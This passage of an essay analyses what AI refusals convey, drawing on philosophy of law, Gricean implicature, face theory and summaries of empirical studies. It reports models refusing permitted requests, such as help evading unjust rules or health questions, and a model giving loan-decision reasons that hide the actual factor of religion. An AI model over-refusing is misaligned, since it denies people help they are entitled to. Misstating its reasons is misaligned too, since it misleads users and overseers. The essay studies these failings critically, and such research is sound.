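A better reply is that legislatures express attitudes without having a single mind. Anderson and Pildes consider several reasons to doubt this. One is that majorities can prefer bill A to bill B, B to C, and C to A, so that the order of the votes decides which bill wins. Another is that legislators vote for the same bill with different private motives, or as part of a deal. Anderson and Pildes answer that courts treat the winning bill as valid law however the votes were ordered, and can just as well treat it as having a purpose.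 Congress also has conventions about which accounts of a bill count most, such as the committee's official report. As for deals and compromises, individuals are often conflicted too.

Training an AI assistant combines the judgments of many people with different motives, and a different batch of raters might have produced a different assistant. That alone doesn't prevent people from finding a purpose in how the finished assistant behaves.

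However, Anderson and Pildes say that the members of a group must be able to understand themselves as expressing its attitude. In their example, neighbours who each start digging out the same snowbound street aren't doing it together until they commit to one another to do so, even if they all know what the others are doing and keep out of one another's way. Raters who separately mark down crude jokes are like neighbours who haven't made that commitment. The legislature argument therefore works better for a developer, whose staff can jointly adopt a rule, than for a model. Anyone who attributes attitudes to the model itself has to rely on the claim that its conduct makes sense as a response to reasons.

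### Refusals as policies

An assistant that refuses a request one day and grants it the next may not seem to be following any principle. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often this happens by giving four small open models 876 harmful requests, 20 times each, while varying the random numbers used to generate each reply and the "temperature", a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of words. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests did not always get the same kind of response (refusal, partial help or full help).

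The models treated most requests the same way every time. The variation was concentrated in certain subjects, such as copyrighted material, where they wavered a great deal, and they hardly wavered at all on requests about self-harm. Some of the apparent switching was noise from the model that classified the replies. People with firm principles also waver over borderline cases, so these results don't show that the models lacked firm principles.

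In its constitution for Claude, its AI model, Anthropic asks Claude to imagine 1,000 users sending the same message. Claude usually can't tell which of them mean harm, so its response is more like a policy than an individual choice. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one user in 1,000, or one in a million, could use them to hurt others. Other tasks are fine even if most of the people asking mean harm, because those people could do little damage or because the answer is valuable to everyone else.

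A simple version of this reasoning fits on one line. Suppose a fraction *q* of the senders would use the answer to cause harm *h* each, and each of the others would gain a benefit *b*. Refusing is the better policy when

*qh* > (1 − *q*)*b*

If one sender in 1,000 is malicious, the harm has to be more than 999 times the benefit to justify a refusal.

Anthropic gives the example of a user asking which household chemicals are dangerous to combine. If 1,000 people sent that question, a few might want to make a poisonous gas, but most would be curious or want to avoid an accident, and the information is easy to find. Anthropic says Claude should answer, partly because assuming bad intent would insult people with good reasons to ask. If the user instead requests step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases at home, Claude should hesitate even if the instructions are available elsewhere,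 because providing them readily wouldn't fit its character. This reason concerns what helping would express, much like OpenAI's worry about endorsing a bomb-maker's plan.

If Claude treats a reply as a policy for everyone who might send the same message, a refusal doesn't have to express distrust of the person who gets it. Claude could decline to explain nerve gas to a chemistry teacher while being almost certain that the teacher is harmless. The refusal would still express a judgment about how much the interests of harmless people count against the danger. If Claude refused the question about household chemicals, the hundreds of people who wanted to clean a bathroom safely could fairly complain that the policy gave their interests very little weight.

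A policy can also be partly random. At the rate Dai and colleagues measured, GPT-4.1 would have refused roughly 750 of 1,000 users who asked it to repeat the article "Anti-abortion movements", and the other 250 might not have known that it ever refused this request.

Some refusals follow stable principles and others don't, and consistency alone doesn't show which are which. Larsen found that the models were somewhat more consistent when a request contained a word such as "bomb" or "kill". A model that merely reacted to those words would refuse very predictably without acting on any view about violence. A model acting on a principle against helping bombers would also refuse a request that avoided the word, and it would answer a history student's question about the Blitz. The assistant that mistook "legal insider trading" for a crime fails this kind of test.

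### Stated reasons and operative ones

Observers can't see an assistant's principles directly, and the easiest evidence to collect is the reason it gives for refusing. Most of the models Li and colleagues tested mainly gave ethical reasons, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 92% of the time. Some older models rarely explained their refusals, and 92% of GPT-4o's refusals included no explanation. Li and colleagues point out that a model implicitly endorses a moral principle by citing it. But that principle may not be the one that produced the refusal.

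In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) found such a mismatch in loan decisions. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 pairs of applications with the same financial details but different stated religions. It approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair, it treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem when rejecting one version, but wrote that good credit outweighed the same debts when approving the other. When changing the religion flipped the decision, only 12.4% of the replies cited religion as a factor.

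Someone who read only the rejection would have misunderstood why the model rejected the application. The researchers found the effect of religion by comparing thousands of decisions. Their result supports the claim that observers can learn an assistant's principles from its conduct, provided they look at many cases and don't rely only on the reasons it gives.

Another approach is to remove the stated reason and see whether the decision changes. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had six fairly small open models choose between candidates in factual questions, such as which of several films had a director who died later. Each model also named a fact missing from a rejected candidate's profile. Rastogi then added either a sentence supplying that fact or an irrelevant one of about the same length, and asked again.

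In one group of three models, the missing fact led the model to choose the rejected candidate more often than the irrelevant sentence did. Cases where only the missing fact worked were about 3.6 times as common as cases where only the irrelevant sentence did. The effect didn't show up reliably in a second group of models. In an earlier pilot, about 32% of the specific complaints were wrong, because the profile already contained the fact the model said was missing.

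These were factual puzzles, but the method would be easy to apply to refusals. If an assistant says it won't write a joke because the joke mentions a real person, the user can take the person out and ask again. If the assistant still refuses, the reason it gave doesn't fully explain the refusal.

### Four possible speakers

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a customer assistant on another company's model. A customer asks how a drug that prevents HIV works, and the assistant replies, "I can't help with that." The refusal could have any of four sources, and each would support a different conclusion about whose values it expresses.

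If the refusal comes from the model's training, the same reluctance should appear wherever that model runs, and the customer could check by asking the same model the same question on another website. The model might have learned to avoid the subject of HIV or gay men's health. That tendency would affect many people, though perhaps nobody chose it.

A refusal is more naturally read as expressing the developer's values if the developer's written rules call for it, or if its staff found the tendency during testing and decided to keep it. Unlike the model's raters, the staff can adopt a position together and be asked to defend it. If they never noticed the tendency, it would be fairer to call them careless than hostile.

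If a pharmacy told its assistant not to discuss sexual health, the assistant's refusal to answer a question about HIV expresses the pharmacy's decision. The pharmacy might disapprove of some customers, or it might fear a lawsuit over bad medical advice. The same model would answer the question for a different pharmacy. The developer bears some responsibility for letting businesses give such instructions, but that permission expresses a view about how much businesses may decide for themselves, not about HIV.

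A filter that reacts to the word "sex" has no attitude, but somebody chose the filter and set its sensitivity. If customers complain for months and the company doesn't change the filter, the refusals begin to express the company's indifference.

The customer sees the same five words in every case. Blackburn would let observers attribute an attitude only when they have no other credible explanation, and a single bare refusal almost never meets that standard when any of four sources could have produced it. A refusal can also have more than one source. For example, a pharmacy's vague instruction to "keep it family-friendly" might lead the model to refuse a question about HIV only because the model has learned to treat HIV as indecent.

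### Customers who can leave

Expressive theories of law developed as theories about governments, which can fine and imprison people. An AI company can't, and a user who dislikes its assistant can try another, so the company's attitudes might seem to be a private matter.

Anderson and Pildes apply their account of public meaning to individuals and private groups as well as states, so a company can express contempt just as a legislature can. They treat the state as a special case, however. Courts examine the purposes behind a law partly because they distrust political power, and a state owes equal concern to all its citizens, while a company may reasonably care more about its customers than about other people. The objection therefore concerns which attitudes a company owes people and who may enforce them, but it doesn't show that a refusal expresses nothing.

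The freedom to switch assistants is also a limited remedy. When a motel turned a family away, the insult remained even if another motel across the road would take them. Members of a group that a request mentions may never have used the assistant, so they can't respond by leaving it. And switching helps only if the alternatives behave differently.

### Refusing to help people break unjust rules

Most assistants respond in much the same way when people want help getting around a rule that doesn't deserve obedience. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) studied such requests in *Blind Refusal*. The rules include a housing policy that discriminates against families, a workplace rule the employer changed retroactively and censorship by an authoritarian government.

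The researchers had a language model write 1,290 requests for help getting around a rule. Most involved a rule that was unjust, absurd, unfairly applied, made by someone without the authority to make it, or open to a justified exception, while a control group involved good rules. Automated checks removed cases where a reasonable person might defend the bad rule, or where the method of evasion gave the model a separate reason to refuse. The researchers sent the requests to 18 versions of models from seven families and collected more than 23,000 replies. They counted a reply as help only if the user could act on it to get around the rule, so sympathy and advice to file a complaint didn't qualify.

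The models refused 75.4% of the requests about bad rules. The refusal rate was still 59.6% after the researchers excluded requests for information that could be dangerous in itself. In more than half of their refusals, the models discussed the specific reason the rule might not deserve obedience.

| | Helped evade bad rules | Helped evade good rules |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 24.6% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4 | 58.0% | 33.5% |

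Versions of GPT-5.4 were the strictest, helping with 7.7% to 10.8% of the requests about bad rules. Giving the main version time to reason before answering made almost no difference. Grok 4 helped most often, largely because it was more permissive about rules in general. Pattison and colleagues thought Claude and Gemini did best at considering whether a rule was legitimate. *Blind Refusal*, published in Philosophy of Computing, a newsletter that Pattison and Lazar help to write, describes each model as having "a fairly consistent character". This is better evidence of principle than Larsen's, because the requests concerned everything from church groups to national governments and didn't all contain the same few alarming words.

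The name "blind refusal" is a little inaccurate. The models helped almost six times as often when the rule was bad as when it was good, so the difference had some effect on their answers. They also had no way to check the users' stories. A tenant who complains of a discriminatory landlord may be telling the truth, but among 1,000 people who send the same message, a few will have invented the landlord's prejudice. That could justify caution where an answer might hurt someone, but it is a much weaker excuse for refusing most of the requests that needed no dangerous information.

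### Values displayed and values held

An assistant displays a value when its reply invokes that value or appears to act on it. It holds the value if it treats the relevant consideration as a reason across many kinds of situations, even when doing so has drawbacks. Holding a value in this sense doesn't require inner feelings. A father who tells his daughter he loves her but never acts in her interests displays love without holding it.

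The blind refusal study provides some evidence about the values models hold. Across many kinds of authority, the models treated the existence of a rule as a reason not to help someone evade it, often after acknowledging that the rule was questionable. A model that explains at length why a rule is unfair and then declines to help displays a concern for fairness, but its conduct suggests that this concern carries less weight than its deference to rules or its caution about users it can't verify. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations. The model that graded the replies also tended to find more discussion of a rule's flaws than human reviewers did, so the reported share of refusals that include such discussion is probably too high.

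In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic instead studied ordinary use. They started with 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude during one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for some subjective judgment. They defined a value as any consideration about what is good or right that seemed to influence a response, and used a Claude model to label the values in Claude's replies. The method draws partly on a book by Anderson, who proposed identifying values by observing how people evaluate things in practice.

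The resulting list contained 3,307 values, including "helpfulness", which appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, and "filial piety". Claude usually supported the user's values and strongly resisted them in only 3.0% of conversations. Strong resistance includes refusing a request as well as arguing for opposing values. It mostly occurred when users tried to obtain harmful or explicit material. Claude often expressed the same value as the user when it supported them, but it did this in only 1.2% of the cases where it strongly resisted.

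Claude stated its values more openly when it resisted, and it mostly named ethical and intellectual ones such as "harm prevention" and "intellectual honesty". Huang and colleagues suggest that such moments reveal the system's priorities more clearly, much as people discover their principles when challenged. They may be right, but the pattern could also arise because an assistant often gives a reason when it refuses a request and has no need to when it grants one. Companies also train assistants on examples of how to give those reasons politely. The loan decisions show that a fluent justification may have little to do with the actual decision.

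Huang and colleagues acknowledge that conversations alone can't fully show a model's underlying values. They also used Claude to label Claude's replies, which may have biased the results towards values Anthropic had trained it to recognize. The study is good evidence of the values Claude displayed to users in early 2025, and because it covers a wide range of conversations, it is also some evidence of the values Claude held.

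The refusals are the weakest part of that evidence. If Claude cites "harm prevention" when it declines to help a hacker, it has only given the expected reason. A more telling case would be a user who asks for help with a cheap garden heater and never mentions safety. If Claude interrupts the instructions to warn about carbon monoxide, it has treated preventing harm as a reason unprompted.

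## How a refusal implies more than it says

A single refusal is weak evidence of an assistant's values, but people often infer much more from it than it states. Linguists have studied how such inferences work in human conversation, and most start from the philosopher Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975).

### Grice's account of conversation

Grice observed that people in a conversation usually share some purpose, even if it's only to pass the time. Each expects the other to contribute what that purpose calls for at that point. Grice named this expectation the cooperative principle and divided it into four groups of maxims:

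- Quantity: give as much information as the conversation needs, and no more.
- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false or have no good evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Speakers often seem to break a maxim while still cooperating. In Grice's best-known example, a professor writes a reference for a student who has applied for a philosophy job, saying only that the student has excellent English and came to tutorials regularly. The professor must know more than that, and that the reader wants more. He is still cooperating, or he wouldn't have written at all. The reader can make sense of the letter only by supposing that the professor thinks the student is bad at philosophy but doesn't want to write that down. The professor can see that the reader will work this out, and does nothing to prevent it. Grice called a message that is conveyed in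 this way, without being said, an implicature.

People often refuse one another by implicature. Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, give the example of someone who answers an invitation with "I have a lot of work to do". The sentence mentions only work, but the host knows not to expect them. Hota and Jokinen call implicature systematic but not automatic, because the same words can convey something else in another setting. The same reply would not be a refusal if a friend had asked how the week was going.

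Speakers can cancel an implicature without contradicting themselves. The professor could add, "I don't mean to imply that he's a weak philosopher. I only taught him English." He couldn't cancel what he said, because "his English is excellent, but I don't mean that it's good" contradicts itself. The setting can also cancel an implicature. If the employer's form asked only about English and attendance, the professor would imply nothing about philosophy by giving the same short answer. Grice thought every conversational implicature could be cancelled, but he didn't think this was enough to prove that something was an implicature.

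### Working out what a refused joke conveys

Suppose a user opens a new conversation and asks for a joke about a religious group. The assistant replies, "I can't help with jokes about that group." The user might reason as follows:

1. The assistant has stated that it can't help with jokes about this group.
2. Assistants write jokes all the time, so it probably doesn't lack the ability. "Can't" must mean that it won't or mustn't.
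3. An assistant normally gives people what they ask for, so there must be some reason against it here.
4. It mentioned the group but no practical obstacle, so the reason probably has to do with joking about that group.
5. It could have foreseen this conclusion and did nothing to prevent it.

The refusal implies only that the assistant, or whoever set its rules, objects to jokes about the group. The reason might be that such jokes are cruel, that the group has suffered enough already, or that the company fears complaints, and the reply doesn't indicate which.

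The words "that group" may imply a little more. When someone says "pick up the tall cup", listeners expect there to be a shorter cup nearby, because otherwise "the cup" would have been enough. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, review an eye-tracking study in which listeners found the tall cup sooner if a short one was also in view. By the same logic, an assistant that avoids all jokes about religion could have said so, so "that group" hints that it would joke about other groups. But the hint is weak, since the assistant may only be echoing the user's request. In the cup study, listeners stopped making this inference when they believed the speaker had a language impairment and heard the speaker add needless adjectives and misname objects. A user who thinks that assistants rely on stock phrases has a similar reason to ignore "that group".

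Now suppose the user asks for the same joke about a second religious group and gets it. This rules out the possibility that the assistant can't write jokes about religious groups or has a rule against all such jokes. Unless the replies differed by chance, the reason must involve some difference between the groups. Perhaps the assistant treats the first group as more vulnerable or quicker to take offence, or gives less weight to the second group's feelings. The comparison makes it much more likely that the refusal was about the group, but it doesn't show whether the attitude behind it was protective or insulting.

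The order of the requests also matters. On Grice's account, a speaker implicates something only if the hearer can work it out from what they both know at the time. When the assistant declined the first joke, nobody had asked for the second, so it can't have been drawing a contrast between them. If it had already joked about the second group in the same conversation, both it and the user would have known about that joke, and the refusal would have conveyed the contrast too, unless the assistant cancelled that implication by explaining the difference. If two strangers find the contrast by comparing screenshots, it may be excellent evidence about the assistant, but the assistant didn't convey it to either of them.

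### The replies the assistant didn't give

The professor's letter is damning because of what he could have written instead. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) describes this as reasoning about alternatives, which include other things a speaker might have said and other things they might have meant. Researchers usually list the alternatives by hand for each experiment, but this is hard to do for open-ended conversation, where the possible replies depend on general knowledge of the world.

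Even a choice between two ways of stating the same fact can be informative. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of minced beef, which a shop can label "75% lean" or "25% fat". The first label may suggest that beef is usually less lean, and the second that it usually contains less fat. Similarly, an assistant could truthfully tell a user either "I joke about some religions" or "I don't joke about some religions". The first makes it sound as if the assistant usually refuses to joke about religions, and the second as if it usually agrees to.

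An assistant asked for the joke has at least four alternatives to a flat refusal. It could comply, perhaps with something gentle about how long the group's services last. If it won't write even that, the user may conclude that it considers any joke about the group unacceptable. It could ask what the joke is for, which would show that the answer depends on the user's purpose. An assistant that refuses without asking seems either not to care about the purpose or to have guessed it already, and a user who only wanted a line for a friend's wedding may resent the guess. It could offer a joke about weddings instead, which would show that it objects to the target and not to joking. Or it could explain its reason, so that the user doesn't have to guess it.

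A bare refusal such as "I can't help with that" does none of these things. It doesn't even identify which part of the request was the problem. The professor's silence about philosophy conveys so much because it has only one plausible explanation, whereas an assistant's silence about its reasons has many, as does the pharmacy's reply about HIV. Users have to choose among these explanations based on what they already believe about AI companies and about how other people treat them.

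Grice's theory also suggests that a bare refusal may implicate less than a longer one. He recognized that a speaker can openly opt out of a maxim, for example by saying, "I cannot say more; my lips are sealed." Because the speaker admits to withholding information, the hearer doesn't need to suppose a hidden message to make sense of the remark. When a minister answers a question with "no comment", journalists may draw conclusions about why, but the minister hasn't implicated any of them. Similarly, users can draw conclusions from a bare refusal, but the assistant has implicated few of them.

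### Four messages in one reply

People often run together several things that a reply can convey. Suppose the assistant had written, "I can't help with this hateful joke."

| Kind of message | What the reply conveys |
|---|---|
| Said | The assistant won't help with the joke |
| Presupposed | The joke is hateful |
| Implicated | The user shouldn't have asked for it |
| Inferred as a symptom | The model's training or rules made it wary of jokes about this group |

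A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "It was Jesus who set me free", which takes for granted that somebody did. Presuppositions usually survive when the speaker turns the sentence into a question. "I can't help with this hateful joke" presupposes that the joke is hateful, and so does "Can anyone help with this hateful joke?" "I can't help with that" doesn't presuppose that the request was improper, so if users feel accused by it, the accusation doesn't come from a presupposition.

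Presupposed accusations are awkward to answer. Listeners tend to treat a presupposition as settled, a process that *What is Presupposition Accommodation, Again?* (von Fintel, 2011) describes as adjusting the context "quietly and without fuss". If the user replies, "All right, what about a limerick?", they have left the word "hateful" unchallenged. To challenge it, they would have to drop the subject of jokes and argue about their own motives. Experimenters disagree about how automatically people accept false presuppositions, and it seems to depend partly on the wording.

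When the gay teenager asked how to tell whether a classmate liked him, the assistant replied, "I can't produce sexual content." This implies, but doesn't presuppose, that his question was sexual. An assistant could state the same thing in a list of its features, and nobody would feel accused. But as an answer to his question, it is relevant only if he had asked for sexual content, so he may well take the reply to mean that he had. This implicature depends on the maxim of Relation. The assistant could cancel it by adding that his question wasn't sexual, though that would sound a little absurd.

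In his 1957 article "Meaning", Grice contrasted the way words mean things with the way spots mean measles. A doctor can infer measles from spots even though the spots aren't meant to communicate anything. Similarly, if a researcher finds that an assistant refuses 90 of 100 requests for jokes about one religion and 10 of 100 about another, she can conclude that something in its training or filters treats the two differently, however politely it phrases each refusal. This conclusion doesn't depend on the cooperative principle, and the assistant can't cancel it with a denial, because the researcher would treat the denial as more data.

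### Which messages need an intention

Something can be a symptom without anyone intending it. What a reply says and presupposes depends mainly on the conventions of English, so anyone who reads "this hateful joke" can see that the phrase presupposes that the joke is hateful, whatever produced it. Grice held that, strictly speaking, a speaker says something only if they also mean it, so on his view a program without intentions only produces sentences. But users still read those sentences the same way, and can fairly complain if one is false or insulting.

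Implicature is harder to ascribe to an AI because, in the last step of Grice's reasoning, the speaker intends the hearer to reach the unstated conclusion, or is at least willing to let them. Interpretationists such as Dennett could attribute this willingness to a model, along with beliefs and desires. They might cite the fact that the model corrects some misunderstandings and not others. Anyone who denies that models have intentions will also deny that they have this willingness.

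The philosophers Saul and Green define implicature normatively, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Implicature*. Roughly, this means that what a remark implicates depends on what the hearer has a right to conclude from it, and not only on what the speaker had in mind. By this definition, an assistant that refused to answer a teenager's question could implicate that the question was indecent, even if the assistant had no mind. This is close to Anderson and Pildes's idea of public meaning and has the same weakness, since somebody has to decide which conclusions are reasonable.

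Another option is to look for a human author, such as the engineer who presumably wrote DeepSeek's "Content Exists Risk" message and meant it to convey something. But that engineer was writing for everyone whose request the filter would block, so the message can't imply anything about one user's motives. Most refusals have no such author, because the model composes each one afresh. For those, it is safest to hold the assistant to what it said and presupposed, and to treat an accusation as implied only if a reasonable user would find it hard to read the reply any other way.

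### Refusals and face

Grice's maxims concern the exchange of information, so they don't explain why people take such trouble over saying no. The sociologist Erving Goffman (1967) offered an explanation based on face, the self-image that people claim in company and work to protect. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson (1987) divided face into positive face, the wish for others to value one's self-image, and negative face, the wish to act without interference. A refusal threatens both. If a friend won't lend you her car, she undermines your belief that she'd be glad to help you and stops you from driving to the coast.

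People therefore add other words to their refusals. Leslie Beebe and colleagues (1990) distinguished the words that refuse from the additions that soften the refusal. In "I'd love to, but I can't", only the second half refuses, and "I'd love to" on its own would be an acceptance. Li and colleagues, who based their classification of AI refusals on this work, point out that each addition also threatens someone's face. Apologies and explanations protect the hearer's face but somewhat damage the speaker's own. Criticism attacks the hearer's positive face. Even a helpful suggestion imposes on the hearer's negative face, because it steers them towards something they didn't ask for.

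It isn't clear how much of this applies to machines. A person who apologizes gives up a little standing, but an assistant seems to have none to lose, so its "I'm sorry" may mean less. Still, people do extend some courtesy to computers. *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (Rao, Wu and Cai, 2025) recounts an experiment by Clifford Nass and colleagues in which participants rated a computer's performance. They gave kinder ratings when that same computer asked for them than when they answered on another computer or on paper, as if the machine had feelings they could hurt. If people protect a computer's face, they may also feel that a computer can threaten theirs, though the experiment didn't test this.

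The reason given for a refusal also affects who loses face, because it implies who is responsible. Li and colleagues, drawing on older work about excuses, distinguish reasons based on inability, policy and ethics. An assistant that claims inability, for example by saying it doesn't know enough about the religion to joke about it, takes the blame and spares the user. This is also the easiest reason to disprove, since a user who rewords the request and gets a good joke will know that the excuse was false, and may wonder what the real reason was.

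If an assistant declines to write a joke by saying that its guidelines don't allow it, it places responsibility with an outside authority. A shop assistant who blames head office does the same, and the customer can sympathize because they are both stuck with the rule. This is less convincing from an AI, because the company that wrote the guidelines usually trained the assistant too. Users may think the company is using its own rules to avoid responsibility.

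An ethical reason, such as "jokes like that demean people", puts the responsibility on the user by implying that they wanted something demeaning. It threatens the user's positive face more than other kinds of reason do, but it also makes clearest what the assistant objects to. Being clearer here means being less polite, and no wording is likely to satisfy everyone who might send the same request.

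### Whether people read AI messages as they read human ones

All of this reasoning assumes that the speaker chose the words for a reason. People relax that assumption for some human speakers. In a study that Wu and Cai review, a speaker looked into a refrigerator and said, "there are bananas and apples", without mentioning the pears. Asked to explain the omission, participants put it down to inability rather than unwillingness about twice as often when the speaker wasn't a native speaker. Users who think of an assistant as clumsy could excuse a strange refusal in the same way.

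*Capable but not cooperative?* (Mayn, Loy and Demberg, 2024) tested whether people make such allowances for ChatGPT. Forty English speakers saw sets of three objects. Each set came with a one-word message that ChatGPT had supposedly sent to pick out one object. In a typical critical trial, the objects included a red square and a red circle, and the message was "red". Participants knew that ChatGPT could have sent "circle" but had no message for "square". A helpful sender who meant the circle would have said "circle", so "red" implies the square. Participants divided 100 points among the objects according to how likely ChatGPT was to have meant each one. Someone who took "red" literally would give the square about 50 points.

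| Supposed sender | Average points for the implied object |
|---|---|
| Adult | 70.8 |
| ChatGPT | 60.4 |
| Four-year-old child | 56.8 |

The effect for ChatGPT, measured from the literal reader's 50 points, was about half as large as for an adult. When participants explained one of their answers, 11 of 40 in the ChatGPT group described the correct inference, compared with 17 of 40 for the adult and 6 of 40 for the child. The adult and child results came from an earlier experiment with the same design, so the researchers didn't randomly assign participants to the three senders. Still, the gap between ChatGPT and the adult is unlikely to be due to chance.

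When asked afterwards how likely ChatGPT was to be capable of the necessary reasoning, participants gave an average rating of 4.05 out of 5. Mayn and colleagues suggest that people may believe ChatGPT could choose the most helpful message without believing that it would. Another explanation they offer is that some participants hadn't noticed the inference until the final questionnaire explained it. That could account for the high ratings, but it doesn't easily account for the gap between senders, since people in the adult condition had to solve the same puzzle.

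Rao and colleagues found a similar discount with irony. They had 59 Mandarin speakers read short exchanges in which one person says something like "I ate fried chicken all day today" and gets the reply "You ate so healthily!" About half the participants believed that the replies came from a person, and the rest that they came from an AI companion. The replies were identical. Participants classified them as follows:

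| Reading of the reply | From a person | From an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Irony | 842 | 634 |
| Misunderstanding | 177 | 455 |
| Politeness | 102 | 40 |

Participants still most often read the AI's replies as ironic, but they were much more likely to assume a misunderstanding than they were with a human. A brain response that researchers associate with working out a non-literal meaning was also weaker in the AI group. But in an older study of a system that predated large language models, people rated the system's irony as about as intentional as a human's. Rao and colleagues suspect that those participants were applying social habits without thinking, or treating the machine as an extension of its programmer.

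The discount can shrink when people see the AI as a partner. Das, Demberg and Feit (*Must AI Spell It Out?*, 2026) cited the ChatGPT experiment as a reason to doubt that people would fill in what an AI leaves unsaid, then tested this in a more practical task. Their 114 participants watched 24 changing numbers from four drones and clicked any that became critical. For one group, a voice assistant sometimes left the drone's name out of an alert, saying something like "battery low", if an earlier briefing had given the participant enough information to work out which drone it meant. Participants clicked an intended number first 92.7% of the time, compared with the 29.0% expected if they had relied only on the literal words.

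Das and colleagues note that the participants and the assistant received the same briefing from a fictional "Mission Control", and that the task presented them as collaborators. That may explain why people were so willing to infer what the assistant's messages left unsaid. But the experiment had no human speaker for comparison, so it can't show that people read as much into the assistant's messages as they would into a person's. The participants also had a strong incentive to work out which drone was in trouble, whereas a user who is refused a joke may not care enough to work out why.

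None of these experiments involved refusals. Participants had to work out which object or drone a speaker meant, not what the speaker thought of them. The results weaken the claim that refusals carry implicatures, but they don't refute it. If a librarian and an AI assistant turn down the same question in the same words, people will probably be slower to conclude that the assistant meant to accuse them of something, and more likely to suspect a mistake. Some will still feel accused, and companies encourage this by presenting their assistants as attentive partners.

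The discount may also be out of date. Mayn and colleagues' participants believed they were dealing with ChatGPT 3.5, and rated their experience with ChatGPT at only about 2 out of 5. Wu and Cai attribute the weaker reading of irony to a belief that AI is unreliable about facts, and they expect such discounts to fade as people come to see AI as more knowledgeable. They predict that people will eventually be more surprised by an absurd remark from an AI than from a human adult. If so, users will find it harder to excuse an insulting refusal as a mistake.

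Even if people heavily discount what an assistant seems to mean, they can still learn from how it behaves. Someone who thinks a chatbot is a machine reacting to keywords won't feel accused of bigotry when it refuses. But they can notice that it reacts to the name of one religion and not another, and hold the company responsible for the difference.

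## What refusals tell the person who asked

People may give a machine some benefit of the doubt, but they have less reason to if it openly criticizes them when it refuses. Current assistants often do this. When they refuse a harmful request, they usually give a moral reason and hardly ever apologize.

### How assistants word their refusals

The most detailed evidence on wording comes from an August 2026 study by Li and colleagues. They tested sixteen models, including fairly recent ones such as GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 200 prompts covering fourteen kinds of harm. Of these prompts, 132 came from SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests for testing refusals, and 68 came from real conversations with chatbots. The models refused 95% of requests about violent crimes but only 47% of requests for specialized advice, such as medical or legal advice.

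The researchers coded the replies in three layers:

1. What the reply did: it delivered everything requested, part of it or none of it.
2. What reason it gave for delivering nothing: ethics, company policy, inability or no reason at all.
3. How it worded the refusal: openly or by implication, and with or without eleven possible extras, such as an apology, a hedge, a moral criticism or an offer of other help.

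Suppose a user asks for a threatening letter to a neighbour and the assistant replies, "I'm sorry, but I can't write that. Threatening people is wrong, and you'd do better to talk to her." The assistant delivers nothing, gives an ethical reason and refuses openly. It also apologises, criticises the request and advises the user to behave better. Only replies that delivered nothing went on to the second and third layers, so the results leave out replies that answered the request but added a lecture.

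Two of the researchers coded 100 replies by hand and agreed every time on the first two layers. GPT-5.5 then coded the full set. It matched the human coders on the reason for 72 of 77 refusals, but was less reliable on finer points such as whether a suggestion was moralizing.

The models cited ethics in 70% of refusals, gave no reason in 23%, cited company policy in 6% and cited inability in 1%. A reply counted as ethical if it mentioned harm or the law, so the category covers both a warning like "that could injure someone" and an insult like "you should be ashamed." The prompts were harmful by design, and few people would object to an assistant calling a murder plan wrong. Still, only 7% of refusals cited policy or inability, the reasons that would spare the user embarrassment.

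People often soften a refusal by delaying it or sounding unsure. The models rarely delayed a refusal and never sounded unsure. They refused openly 90% of the time and put an explanation first in only 3% of refusals. Practical help was more common, with 55% of refusals offering to do something else and 39% providing an alternative.

OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate was between 0% and 4%. Expressions of sympathy or agreement didn't become more common as apologies declined. Li and colleagues don't know whether the companies wanted firmer refusals or whether the decline was a side effect of training for something else.

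Losing the apology may not matter much in itself, since users probably learned to ignore one that came with nine refusals out of ten. But OpenAI's models also became more critical as they stopped apologizing. GPT-4o gave no reason for most of its refusals, whereas GPT-5.3 more often criticized the request and steered the user towards something else. Anthropic's models were already critical in early 2024. Users who once got "Sorry, I can't help with that" are now more likely to get a reason, which may be unwelcome.

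A chatbot can apologize for refusing a request and still moralize. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, studied chatbot refusals using appraisal, a linguistic framework for analysing how people express approval and disapproval. The chatbots apologized first, then treated the request as a question of proper behaviour, telling users what was "important" and "not appropriate". These phrases leave out whose opinion they express, so they can sound like settled facts. A user can dispute "our company doesn't allow this" more easily than "it's important to respect others", because disputing the second seems like arguing against respect.

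### Disapproval and sympathy

Refusals about suicide and self-harm contained more sympathy and more apologies than those about any other kind of harm, yet about 40% still expressed moral disapproval. Li and colleagues find this worrying because people who think about hurting themselves often feel ashamed already, and British clinical guidance tells staff to be non-judgmental. Calling an act harmful counted as moral disapproval, so some of these replies may have expressed concern more than blame, though a person in distress might not notice the difference.

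Sympathy can also imply criticism. When a prompt asked where to stab someone to paralyse them, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and encouraged the user to speak to a mental health professional if they were having thoughts about harming others. When another prompt asked for chatrooms that distribute child sexual abuse material, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the number of a helpline for people struggling with attraction to children. The coding scheme counted both replies as sympathetic. Such sympathy appeared in 23% of refusals about sex crimes and 8% of refusals about hate.

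Li and colleagues argue that these replies treat the user as mentally ill. Grice's maxim of Relation explains why. A helpline number is relevant only if the user might need it, so offering one implies that they might. Adding "if" weakens this implication but doesn't remove it. For example, telling a sober colleague "If you've been drinking, don't drive" still suggests that they might have been drinking.

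The implication seems fair for the chatrooms. Hardly anyone has an innocent reason to ask for them, and the helpline might prevent a crime. But the question about stabbing could come from a crime novelist, who might reasonably resent the suggestion of therapy.

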